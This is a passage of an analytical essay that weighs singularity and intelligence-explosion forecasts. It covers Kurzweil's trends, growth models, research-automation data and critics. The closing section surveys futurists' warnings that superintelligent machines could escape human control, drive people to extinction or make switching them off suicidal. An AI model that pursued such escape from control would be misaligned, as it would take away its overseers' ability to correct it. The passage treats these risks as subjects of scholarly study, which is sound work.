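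*End of the world in 2026?* attributes the failure to the formula ignoring finite resources. Limited resources are the usual reason for an S-curve, but population growth slowed while food supplies per person were rising, and birth rates fell first in the richest countries. Women had an average of about five children in the early 1960s and now have little more than two, as child deaths have fallen, girls have stayed longer at school and contraception has spread. Von Foerster and his colleagues had expected that people would need some deliberate control mechanism to bring the average family down to just above two children. China imposed one, but most countries reached that level without it.

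The growth ended because people changed their behaviour, which no one could have predicted from two thousand years of population figures. This is a serious problem for any forecast that relies on a long and accurate fit. The formula had been accurate enough that, by its creators' calculation, Napoleon could have used it to predict the doomsday to within 30 years. They gave their own date a margin of error of five and a half years, but that margin assumed that the formula would continue to apply. The date was also less certain than the margin suggests, since *End of the world in 2026?* reports that a curve reaching infinity around 2100 also fits reasonably well.

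### The law of accelerating returns

The usual objection to extending an exponential trend is that growth will run out of resources. Rabbits in Australia multiplied exponentially until they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, accepts this for any single technology. Each one follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off as engineers exhaust the method. But he argues that engineers switch to a new method as the old one nears its limit, and that the successive S-curves add up to an exponential. He expects this to continue because better tools help people build the next generation of tools, and because a technology that becomes more useful attracts more money.

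Kurzweil's best evidence is the price of computing. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century by how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. Engineers changed methods four times, from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The speed that $1,000 would buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Moore's law describes only the last method. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019, when chip features would be a few atoms wide, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to take over.

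The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curves he wanted. Kurzweil replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that adding more machines made the trend clearer, and asked whether Lanier really thought a calculator from about 1901 had offered better value than the computers of 2001. This reply is convincing for computing, because speed and price are measurable and no selection of real machines would make the trend disappear.

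But the trend did not continue as he predicted. In the 2005 appendix, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10,000 trillion calculations per second by about 2023, his lower estimate for one human brain. Nvidia's RTX 4080, a graphics card that cost $1,199 at its launch in late 2022, performs about 49 trillion standard calculations per second. Even after adjusting for inflation, that is less than a hundredth of what he predicted. AI programs can use coarser arithmetic, which the card performs much faster, but still not fast enough to close the gap.

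Kurzweil's figure for 2010 was about a trillion calculations per second for $1,000. Measured from that figure, the card represents a doubling roughly every two and a third years, whereas his formula required about one doubling a year. Computing has kept getting exponentially cheaper, as the part of his law that critics most often attack predicted. His law also predicted a second level of growth, in which the doublings come faster and faster, and that part failed.

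The argument does not guarantee that a new method will be ready when the old one runs out, or that it will be as good. Kurzweil recognises this when he says that anyone extending an exponential must check that future technologies can support it. The forecast therefore depends on an engineering judgement about those technologies as well as on the past curve. World population also went through something like a series of S-curves, as farming and then industry raised the number of people the land could support, but that series ended.

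Kurzweil also applies his law to technology as a whole. He says the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Overall progress has no unit comparable to calculations per dollar, so it is hard to see how anyone could check this claim.

The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, objects that Kurzweil's reasoning quickly becomes absurd if taken literally. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that people would achieve twenty years' worth of progress in the fourteen years to 2014, and the same amount in the next seven. If the periods kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. This result depends on the halving, which implies hyperbolic growth. If the rate of progress instead doubles every decade, as Kurzweil says, the periods are about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4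 years, and they shrink too slowly to add up to a finite total. The literal reading is therefore unfair to Kurzweil's law, though his rounded numbers do suggest halving.

### The chart of milestones

The best-known picture of accelerating progress is a chart in *The Singularity Is Near* called "Countdown to Singularity". Each point marks a major event, from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Complex cells came two billion years after the first life, while the World Wide Web came fourteen years after the personal computer. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten, and the points fall close to a straight line.

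The line shows something closer to hyperbolic growth, although Kurzweil presents it as evidence of exponential growth. On such a line, the wait for the next event is a roughly constant fraction of the time left until the present. If each event comes halfway between the previous one and today, for example, the waits keep halving, as doubling times do in hyperbolic growth. Infinitely many events then pile up where the horizontal axis reaches zero, which is today or whatever date the person drawing the chart chose as "the present".

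The line on Kurzweil's chart stops about thirty years before the present. Kevin Drum, a blogger, extended it in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) and found that the singularity should be "right on our doorstep", not forty years away. Kevin Kelly developed the point in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his website The Technium. He argued that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800, and that it would have placed the singularity in 1800.

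Kelly was right about where the line leads, but he was wrong that exponential growth makes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. It does so when only the vertical axis is logarithmic and time runs along an ordinary scale. His argument also needs one more step, because Franklin would have found that Kurzweil's pre-1800 events, measured back from 1800, curved away from the line at the recent end. Major events just before 1800 were still many decades apart, so to straighten the line Franklin would have had to add some recent events that seemed important to him. People probably would do that. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has made similar lists, warns that they may show only that people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones.

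Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He said that a straight line can be extended only when time is on a linear scale, and that the milestone charts show only past acceleration. This answers Drum, but it also means that the charts cannot be used to predict when a singularity will occur.

The biologist PZ Myers objected that many of the events were chosen arbitrarily. For example, the chart's entries for the past few tens of millions of years include the appearance of the apes, the human family, the genus *Homo*, *Homo sapiens* and finally modern humans. Each group belongs to the one before it, so the list narrows to our own branch of evolution, which is partly why the gaps get shorter. A chart of the events leading to any other living species could show the same pattern without being evidence of acceleration.

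Kurzweil answers such objections with a second chart, which combines fifteen lists of important events from sources including *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points scatter more widely, but they follow the same downward trend. This is good evidence that Kurzweil did not pick the events to suit his theory. The pattern could still reflect human choices, because people wrote all fifteen lists, and people know more about recent history and care more about their own ancestors. Several of the lists come from specialists in human origins, and two are by one person, the physicist Theodore Modis.

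The fifteen lists also have no bearing on Kelly's objection. They use the same axes, so their trend also leads to the present.

Modis grouped the events on thirteen of the lists into 28 "canonical milestones", which Kurzweil printed as further support. Yet Modis became one of the strongest critics of the singularity. He argues that Kurzweil has mistaken the early part of an S-curve for an exponential. In 2021 he checked whether milestones had kept arriving at the predicted pace. The previous twenty years should have brought five as important as the internet, the transistor, nuclear energy or the discovery of DNA's structure, but he found none.

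Modis's test makes a clear prediction, which makes it more useful than another argument about the shape of a curve. But the result depends on what he counts as a milestone, just as Kurzweil's chart depends on Kurzweil's choices. Historians may also need decades to recognise a milestone. Modis wrote before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and many people would now add large language models to the list. Even then, milestones would be well behind the predicted schedule unless somebody could name several others.

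### Looking for the knee

Kurzweil often says that technology is reaching the "knee of the curve", the point where an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. Modis and Hofstadter both objected that an exponential has no knee. Where the curve seems to bend depends on the scale of the graph. If a quantity doubles every year, a graph covering ten years seems to bend upwards in about the seventh year. On a graph covering twenty years, the bend appears in about the seventeenth year, and the curve still looks flat in the seventh.

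Kurzweil conceded in his reply to Kelly that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere, but said that its effects differ along the way. When the early internet grew from 10,000 connected computers to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Growth from 10 million to 20 million was also a doubling, but it affected society as a whole. This is a good answer, and it means that the knee of the curve is a real-world threshold, such as the point at which most people are online or a machine can do a researcher's job.

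But neither the curve nor the fifteen lists show where such a threshold lies. Kurzweil locates it using estimates of what it takes to simulate a brain, and a smooth graph of computer prices does little to support those estimates.

### What economic growth shows

The economist Robert Gordon has pointed out that economic growth is not accelerating, as it should be if technology as a whole were accelerating towards a singularity. Measured growth slowed around 1970 and again after the financial crisis of 2008, during the decades in which computing improved fastest. He sees no sign of an intelligence explosion in the figures.

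In the 2005 appendix, Kurzweil wrote that recessions are weak cycles on top of exponential growth, and that the economy "snaps back" each time to where it would have been without them. After the 2008 financial crisis, however, American output started growing again but stayed well below its earlier trend.

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale University, examined the conditions under which cheaper computing would cause an economic singularity. The outcome depends on how easily computers can replace other things, especially human labour. If they replace it poorly, computing becomes a smaller part of total spending as it gets cheaper, and the work that computers can't do limits growth. If they replace it well, businesses keep shifting towards machines, and growth speeds up because businesses can multiply machines in a way that they can't multiply workers.

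The second case should leave signs in the data well before any singularity. Productivity should grow faster, the value of machines and other capital should rise relative to output, and the owners of capital should receive a growing share of national income. Nordhaus checked several such signs and found most missing. The main exception was capital's share of income, which had risen. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

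Futurists can reply that official figures undercount free digital services, and that businesses took decades to reorganise around earlier inventions such as electricity. Both are reasonable explanations of why acceleration might be hard to see, but neither is evidence that it is happening.

Economic growth sped up over many centuries, roughly in step with population, so a hyperbola fitted to economic data up to 1960 would have looked as good as von Foerster's. Since then the growth rates of both have fallen. The world economy grew by about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s and about 3 per cent a year in the mid-2020s. Alexander suggests that population growth had driven technology by supplying more people to invent things, so the approach to a singularity stopped when population growth slowed. AI might restart it if companies can turn money into artificial researchers, but that would be a new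 mechanism, and the old trend is not evidence for it.

These figures are much weaker evidence about something that may have begun only in the past year or two. Li and colleagues calculated how soon an ideal observer could distinguish steady exponential progress from progress that accelerates towards infinity at a finite date. This observer sees every improvement as it happens and already knows the starting rate and how strong the acceleration would be. If each improvement raises a system's ability by 10 per cent, their formula, with the growth exponent they use for illustration, requires about 29 improvements to keep the chance of error at 5 per cent. By then ability would have risen about sixteenfold, and in the version of their model without randomness, about two-thirds of the time until ability becomes infinite would have passed. Economists have far worse data than this observer, so a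 few more years of ordinary growth would not rule out an explosion that had only just started.

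## Would machines that improve their own design set off runaway progress?

I. J. Good thought that once a machine could design better machines than people can, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But each new machine might be a smaller improvement than the last. If the first gain is 10 per cent and each later gain is half the one before, the machines will keep improving but never become more than about 21 per cent better than the original.

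The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument more carefully in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine of at least human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
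3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers added "absent defeaters" to every line of his argument, to account for a disaster, a loss of interest or a deliberate decision to stop. He also allowed centuries for AI to arrive, longer than most futurists did.

The argument depends most on the step from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers supported this step with his proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine builds a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, intelligence increases more than tenfold in 25 generations. Chalmers suspected that the thesis was too cautious, because he thought Alan Turing was only somewhat more able than an average person, yet Turing's work led to the computer.

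David Thorstad, another philosopher, replied in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that examples like this can at most support the thesis near the human level. An intelligence explosion requires the thesis to hold over many generations, far outside the range in which anyone has observed it. Chalmers gave no evidence about that range, and it is hard to see where he could have found any in 2010.

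### The equation behind the argument

Researchers usually model the feedback loop with the equation dA/dt = kAʳ. Here A is the ability of the AI system, k sets the overall speed, and r measures how strongly present ability speeds up further improvement. The table uses k = 1 and a starting value of A = 1.

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
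| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | Infinite |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | No value |

With r = 0.5, the solution is A = (1 + t/2)², so the machine keeps improving, but its percentage growth rate steadily falls. With r = 1, growth is exponential. With r = 1.5, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t/2)², which becomes infinite at t = 2. For any r above 1, these starting values give infinity at t = 1/(r − 1), which is 10 for r = 1.1 and 100 for r = 1.01. A small error in r can therefore move the date a long way, or mean that there is no such date.

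The value of r depends on how research works. In a standard economic model that Charles Jones introduced in 1995, the speed of progress is proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β), where L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ is below 1 if extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work, and β is above zero if new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. While people do the research, L doesn't depend on A. But suppose that machines do all of it on a fixed stock of chips, and that A measures how efficiently they use those chips. Doubling A then doubles the number of machine researchers, so L grows in proportion to A and r becomes 1 + λ − β. It exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, meaning that the growth in machine researchers more than offsets the growing difficulty of the research. Someone could therefore try to test Chalmers's thesis by measuring λ and β.

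The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a model of this kind describes a growing number of machine researchers that don't become more intelligent. He calls this a "labour explosion" and regards it as something like a lower bound, since the machines could also work on making their successors more intelligent, though nobody yet has a good model of that.

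### Every cycle takes time

Improvement is continuous in the equation, but companies have to design, train and test each new AI system before it can help with the next. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that growth cannot reach infinity unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

If r = 1.5, each cycle adds A^1.5 to a system's ability, A. Starting at 1, ability rises to 2, then 4.8, 15, 76, 740 and, after six cycles, about 21,000. With six-month cycles, this takes three years. This growth is much faster than exponential, but ability is still finite after any number of years because only finitely many cycles fit into them. The continuous equation with the same exponent, by contrast, reaches infinity at t = 2.

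An infinite result requires infinitely many cycles in a finite time. Cycles of a half, a quarter and an eighth of a year, and so on, all fit into one year. Cycles of one year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on do not fit into any finite time, even though they also shrink toward zero. The cycles therefore have to shrink toward zero fast enough for their total length to be finite. If they do, the size of each improvement hardly matters, and even adding the same fixed amount in every cycle leads to infinity. Li and colleagues reached a matching result in a separate model, in which any fixed delay between making an improvement and using it rules out infinite growth.

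Ord doubts that anyone can bring the time between one generation of AI and the next close to zero. People can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but he expects gains from that alone to run out quickly, and training a better model takes months. He thinks a plausible explosion would start from today's exponential growth, speed up as machines replaced people in the improvement process, settle into much faster exponential growth at machine speed, and finally level off. Limits of chips, training data or neural networks as a method could cause the levelling off, and some of these limits may lie well below the highest intelligence that physics allows.

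Very few forecasters believed in literal infinity, so Ord's result matters more for how people read the evidence. If an AI system's ability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, many would see a hyperbola and try to work out when it would reach infinity. Ord shows that the pattern fits a curve that never does. Progress would still be startlingly fast, and the difference between the curves might not matter to a forecaster who cares about the effect on society.

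### Do ideas get harder to find?

Thorstad mainly disputes the assumption that self-improving machines would grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate for a long time. He considers this a bold claim that needs strong evidence, and he gives reasons to expect the opposite: good ideas become scarcer, a process with many steps tends to stall at its slowest one, and computing has physical limits. He also argues that large increases in resources bring only small gains in ability. In chess, for example, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in playing strength.

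The chess example depends on the scale used to measure playing strength. Strength is normally given as an Elo rating, which is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the odds of beating an opponent. Ord notes that steady gains in Elo are exponential gains in those odds, and neither scale is obviously the right one. Chalmers's argument has the same problem, because "a proportional increase in intelligence" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale for it. Thorstad's other reasons do not depend on the choice of scale.

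Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves had made a related objection in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), an article for MIT Technology Review. They argued that faster hardware is useless without the right software, and that writing it would require a deep scientific understanding of human thought. They said a "complexity brake" slows progress towards that understanding, because the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more special cases they find and the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step. They saw no sign that brain science was advancing exponentially.

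Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that they had overestimated the complexity of the brain. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes of data, which compress to about 50 million because so much of it repeats, and only part of that concerns the brain. The brain's trillions of connections must therefore come from a much simpler design. He also denied that software stands still. On one benchmark for planning problems, computers became about 43 million times faster in fifteen years. Better hardware made them roughly 1,000 times faster, and better algorithms multiplied that by about 43,000.

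The genome argument is weaker than it looks, because a short recipe can be very hard to work out from its result, and a brain also learns most of what it knows. But Allen and Greaves were wrong that AI required understanding human thought first, since engineers built the language models of the 2020s without that understanding. Their more general objection remains, that each step in research takes more work than the last.

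Nicholas Bloom and three other economists measured research productivity in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Chip makers kept up with Moore's law, but by 2014 this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The economists found similar declines in farming and medicine.

Critics of the singularity often cite the figure of 18, though it does less for their case than it seems to. Over those four decades or so, the number of transistors on a chip rose more than a million times while the research workforce grew eighteenfold. Suppose that chips had been able to do the research themselves, and that a million times as many transistors had supplied even a thousand times as much research labour. The workforce would then have grown far faster than the difficulty. Falling research productivity slows progress when the researchers are people, whose numbers grow slowly.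 Whether it stops a loop in which the product does the research depends on how λ compares with β, and the 18 alone does not settle that. (Chips, of course, could not do the research, and every new generation of them needed a more expensive factory.)

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, wrote that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability at it. The argument for runaway progress tends to merge the two, but a program can play superb chess and contribute nothing to the design of chess programs. This objection was stronger in 2016 than it is now, since today's systems write much of the code for their successors. Walsh also pointed out that some problems grow too fast for any hardware. If the work doubles with every item added to a problem, a computer a thousand times faster can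 handle only about ten more items. Such problems still limit what any intelligence could do, though machines could far surpass humans without solving them exactly.

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in a 2017 essay that the idea of a mind rebuilding itself is mistaken. He wrote that human ability lies mostly in tools, books and institutions, and that even a very clever brain could not design a better one alone. In his view, civilisation has improved itself for centuries, but its progress looks steady because new obstacles absorb the extra effort.

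Chollet's point about single minds has less force if the machine is a workforce. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimated how large such a workforce could be in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's chips can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In one set of research tests, a model produced about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's day of work. At that rate, the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten either way. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's, which nobody knows.

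The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, accepts that AI systems now improve parts of the machinery that produces them. He cites AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind program that finds better algorithms, including some for training the language model it is built on. But he thinks improving components under human direction is "a radically different achievement" from a process that sustains itself. He compares the difference to that seen in attempts to create life in the laboratory, where chemists can make many parts of a cell but cannot get them to keep one another going. He also asks how a machine that optimises towards a given goal could arrive at a new framework such as general relativity, and leaves forecasters to explain this.

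The comparison with a cell fails in one respect. A cell dies unless all its essential parts work together, whereas people already do AI research, and companies can hand it over to machines one task at a time. Klainerman's second question is harder to answer. If major advances in AI need new frameworks that only people can supply, people will still limit the pace of progress, however fast machines do everything else.

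### What could hold the loop back

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show how strongly one slow component can limit a whole system. Suppose that training an AI system involves two processes, each using 1 unit of resources, and that AI helps to improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times as efficient cuts the total from 2 units to 1.01, so the system becomes less than twice as efficient. Further gains in the same process add almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because progress speeds up for a while and then stalls. They expect AI to help most where answers are easy to check, as in making existing code run faster, and least in designing new kinds of model. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Tom Davidson and others to reply that runaway progress remains possible if companies automate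 the remaining tasks fast enough. They concede that nobody has data on which tasks those will be.

Computing power is the bottleneck that researchers have studied most. AI researchers test their ideas by training models. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to such experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. Millions of machine researchers would have to share the same chips. Using data from leading AI companies, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated in 2025 how well extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. Two versions of their model gave opposite answers. In one, labour substitutes easily for computing, and a software explosion could proceed on existing chips. In the other, experiments have to grow along with the largest models, labour can hardly substitute for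 computing, and the shortage of chips would prevent a software explosion.

The choice between the two versions depends on whether small experiments show what will work at full size. Researchers can sometimes extrapolate the performance of large models from much smaller ones, but the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains only at large scale. More efficient algorithms alone do not solve the problem. Experiments then need less computing power, but the largest training runs also become more productive, so the gap between the two stays the same. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the Cunningham paper, which calls their findings inconclusive.

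Training data might also run short. According to Chan and colleagues, text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can generate their own practice material and check whether their answers work, which makes AI research a fairly favourable case. Biology and most practical work have no such quick check. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve AI, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. In their model, narrow abilities can take off while broad ones do not, so an intelligence explosion could occur that few people outside the AI companies would notice.

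### How much AI research do machines do?

Public tests show that AI systems are getting better at research tasks, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* observes that such tests cannot measure how much the systems speed up AI development. That requires evidence from inside AI companies. The companies have published some, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has surveyed technical workers.

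| Measure | Who measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approved code written by AI | Anthropic, on itself | From a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 |
| AI research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision | Anthropic, on itself | From about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August |
| Running time of AI agents per human working day | OpenAI, on itself | 3.1 working days in mid-August 2026 |
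| Code merged per engineer per day | Anthropic, on itself | About 8 times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 |
| Productivity gain that staff report | Anthropic, on itself | About 4 times |
| Productivity gain that technical workers report | METR | 1.4 to 2 times |

These figures are all high or have risen, but none measures the speed of research. A longer program isn't necessarily better, and an agent can run for three days without finding anything. The 26 per cent figure is closest to what the argument needs, but Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. According to Li and colleagues, OpenAI acknowledged that its increase in activity coincided with an increase in computing power, and that human direction remained important. Chan and colleagues draw most of their evidence on automation from the companies and accept the figures as reported.

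Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6, OpenAI's newest model, cannot solve some debugging problems from the company's own research that experienced staff can solve, though the staff may need days. However, AI systems have independently found better solutions than people to one research problem in AI safety. An automated system has also written a paper that passed peer review for a workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference.

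Even a reliable measure of how much AI raises productivity would not settle how much it speeds up progress. Anthropic estimated that AI would have to help its staff about ten times as much as it does now to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Mythos is an Anthropic model) disputes this. Ten times the reported fourfold gain would make staff about 40 times as productive, but the post's guess is that speeding up their work about fivefold, an eighth as much, would be enough to double progress. If so, a true fourfold gain would already bring Anthropic close to a doubling, which the post treats as a reason to doubt the fourfold figure.

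### Has progress sped up?

If automated research were already driving an explosion, AI systems should be improving faster and faster. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, is an attempt to measure this from outside AI companies. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. Automation can hardly explain this acceleration, because nine months later AI still wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code. Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem in steps.

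Since then the pace has stayed about the same. In a later Epoch AI analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, growth since September 2024 was 14 points a year, slightly less than the 15 points in the earlier one. The pace did not double again while AI went from writing a few per cent of Anthropic's code to writing most of it.

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, did look like a break in the trend. Anthropic calculated its own version of the index for the model. The Forecasting AI Futures newsletter article *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that growth had sped up by a factor of either 1.86 or 4.28, depending on which earlier model Anthropic chose as the start of the new trend. The higher figure is based on only two months of progress. A single strong model can produce a result like that even if the pace hasn't changed for good, and the later Epoch AI figures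 show no lasting change.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

The pace of progress can stay steady while a feedback loop grows stronger, if the loop is still too weak to make progress accelerate on its own. Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how strong it would have to be. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in human staff or computing power. They start from the rough historical pattern that the efficiency of AI algorithms and the research effort behind it, counting both people and computers, have each tripled every year. For efficiency to keep tripling, something has to keep tripling the research effort.

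Researchers estimate that tripling efficiency alone adds about 7 points to the Epoch index. If each point makes AI research about 15 per cent more productive, 7 points nearly triple research productivity, and self-improvement can continue without more people or chips. But they estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent per point, based on what engineers have reported since coding agents appeared. At that rate, 7 points less than double productivity, so self-improvement is contributing to progress, but progress would slow if AI companies stopped adding staff and computers.

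The comparison between 9 and 15 per cent is the most direct test of the argument so far, but its authors call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It relies on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, and these reports could easily be off by more than the gap between the two numbers. The 9 per cent also appears to be rising, and the authors do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

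Chan and colleagues agree that the gains "have not yet reached the threshold", but they cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it is not independent confirmation. They also calculate what would happen after machines had taken over all AI research, using estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the ratio of λ to β in three areas of AI research. The central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, and any value above 1 means acceleration. With the average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of software quality takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

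This result is uncertain for several reasons. In two of the three areas, the 90 per cent range for the ratio includes values below 1, at which progress would slow down. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who had published papers, which misses unpublished work inside companies. Their data also come from years when computing power was growing very fast, so they may have credited researchers with progress that came from more chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge all of this, and add that the estimates leave out some kinds of improvement, such as better training after the main run, so the true ratio could be higher.

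The λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas economists normally assume that duplicated work keeps λ at or below 1. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, the ratio would fall just short of the threshold. The two values come from the same fit, so one can't be changed independently of the other, but a λ this high is what one would expect if growth in computing power had inflated the estimate.

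Ord's generation time also poses a problem for the calculation by Chan and colleagues. The third doubling in that calculation takes 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks, but training a leading model can take three months or more. The schedule could hold only if each training run brought several doublings, or if most of the gains came from improvements that need no new run. Chan and colleagues mention the second possibility but say they have no direct evidence of how far it could go.

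Better data could narrow most of these gaps, and the AI companies hold nearly all of it. Cunningham and colleagues found no published figure for how much any company spends on running AI systems to do research, although their formula needs one. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. It didn't give the starting share, so outsiders can't tell whether the new share is 1 per cent or most of the total.

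## Do the forecasts play down the dangers?

An intelligence explosion could be a disaster even if it arrived when a futurist predicted. Critics say futurists, especially Kurzweil, take this danger too lightly. But most of the leading futurists have written about it, and some became more pessimistic than their critics. The two sides mainly disagree about how much weight the danger deserves and whether the futurists have good reasons for optimism.

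### What futurists have said about danger

Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that once machines had taken over science and technology, the result might be utopia or "the extermination of the human race". He thought the outcome would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so people should give them the aim of serving human beings. Good (1962) wanted only one such machine to exist eventually, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict.

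The best-known paragraph of his 1965 paper, on the ultraintelligent machine, ends with a condition. Good wrote that the machine would spare people any further inventing only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The condition is nearly circular, because people would already need an obedient machine in order to learn how to keep it obedient. James Barrat complains, in a book extract published as Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We Ever Invent*, that people who quote the paragraph often leave this part out. (Vinge quoted it in full in 1993.)

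By 1998 Good had lost his optimism. He wrote in an autobiographical note, quoted in the New Statesman (2023), that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would keep people from stopping the machines, and that "we are lemmings".

Vinge listed extinction among the possible outcomes, and Moravec described an economic route to it. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes a long passage in which Moravec imagined robotic industries competing for matter, energy and space in a completely free market. They would drive prices up until people could no longer afford to live, even if no robot was hostile. Moravec thought governments could prevent this, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robots' output.

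Kurzweil is the usual target of this criticism. In *I, Robot*, a Newsweek profile, Lyons (2009) wrote that Kurzweil expects superhuman computers to love and honour people as their ancestors. Lyons also wrote that when AI experts at a film festival warned of a dystopia, Kurzweil just sat there smiling and did not argue. In a letter to the magazine, Kurzweil called this "a total misrepresentation". He said that he had devoted large parts of his books and speeches to the dangers of technology and had worked with the US Army on defences against the misuse of biotechnology.

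Kurzweil does discuss the dangers in his books. *The Singularity Is Near* has a long chapter on the "promise and peril" of new technologies, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* has a chapter called "Peril" on nuclear weapons, biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI. Joy quotes him as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", with the caveat that people had always accused him of being an optimist. Taken literally, that allows for an almost 50% chance that humanity does not make it through. He is therefore not ignoring the danger, but this estimate is hard to reconcile with his confident descriptions of life after 2045.

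A more careful form of the charge is that Kurzweil mentions the dangers but assumes that somebody will solve them. In *The Immortal Ambitions of Ray Kurzweil*, a Scientific American review of a documentary about him, John Rennie found him aware of the problems but "blithely optimistic" that they would work out. Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, makes a similar point about the dialogue that ends Kurzweil's 2024 book. In the dialogue, Kurzweil answers a sceptic called Cassandra, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. Sarosiek says Cassandra voices doubts only so that Kurzweil can neutralise them, and that his optimism works as "moral insulation", a belief that innovation will absorb the risks it creates.

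Her review makes the book look more one-sided than it is, because it does not discuss the "Peril" chapter, which comes just before the dialogue. She is more convincing when she says that Kurzweil treats moral questions as engineering problems. Engineers can test whether a cure works, but better engineering will not settle who should receive it first.

### Destruction by small groups

Joy met Kurzweil in the autumn of 1998, and Kurzweil gave him part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before its publication. Joy felt sure that it understated the dangers. He was most troubled, however, by a passage that Kurzweil had quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whom the book named only on the next page. The passage described people letting machines make more and more decisions until they depended on the machines so completely that turning them off "would amount to suicide".

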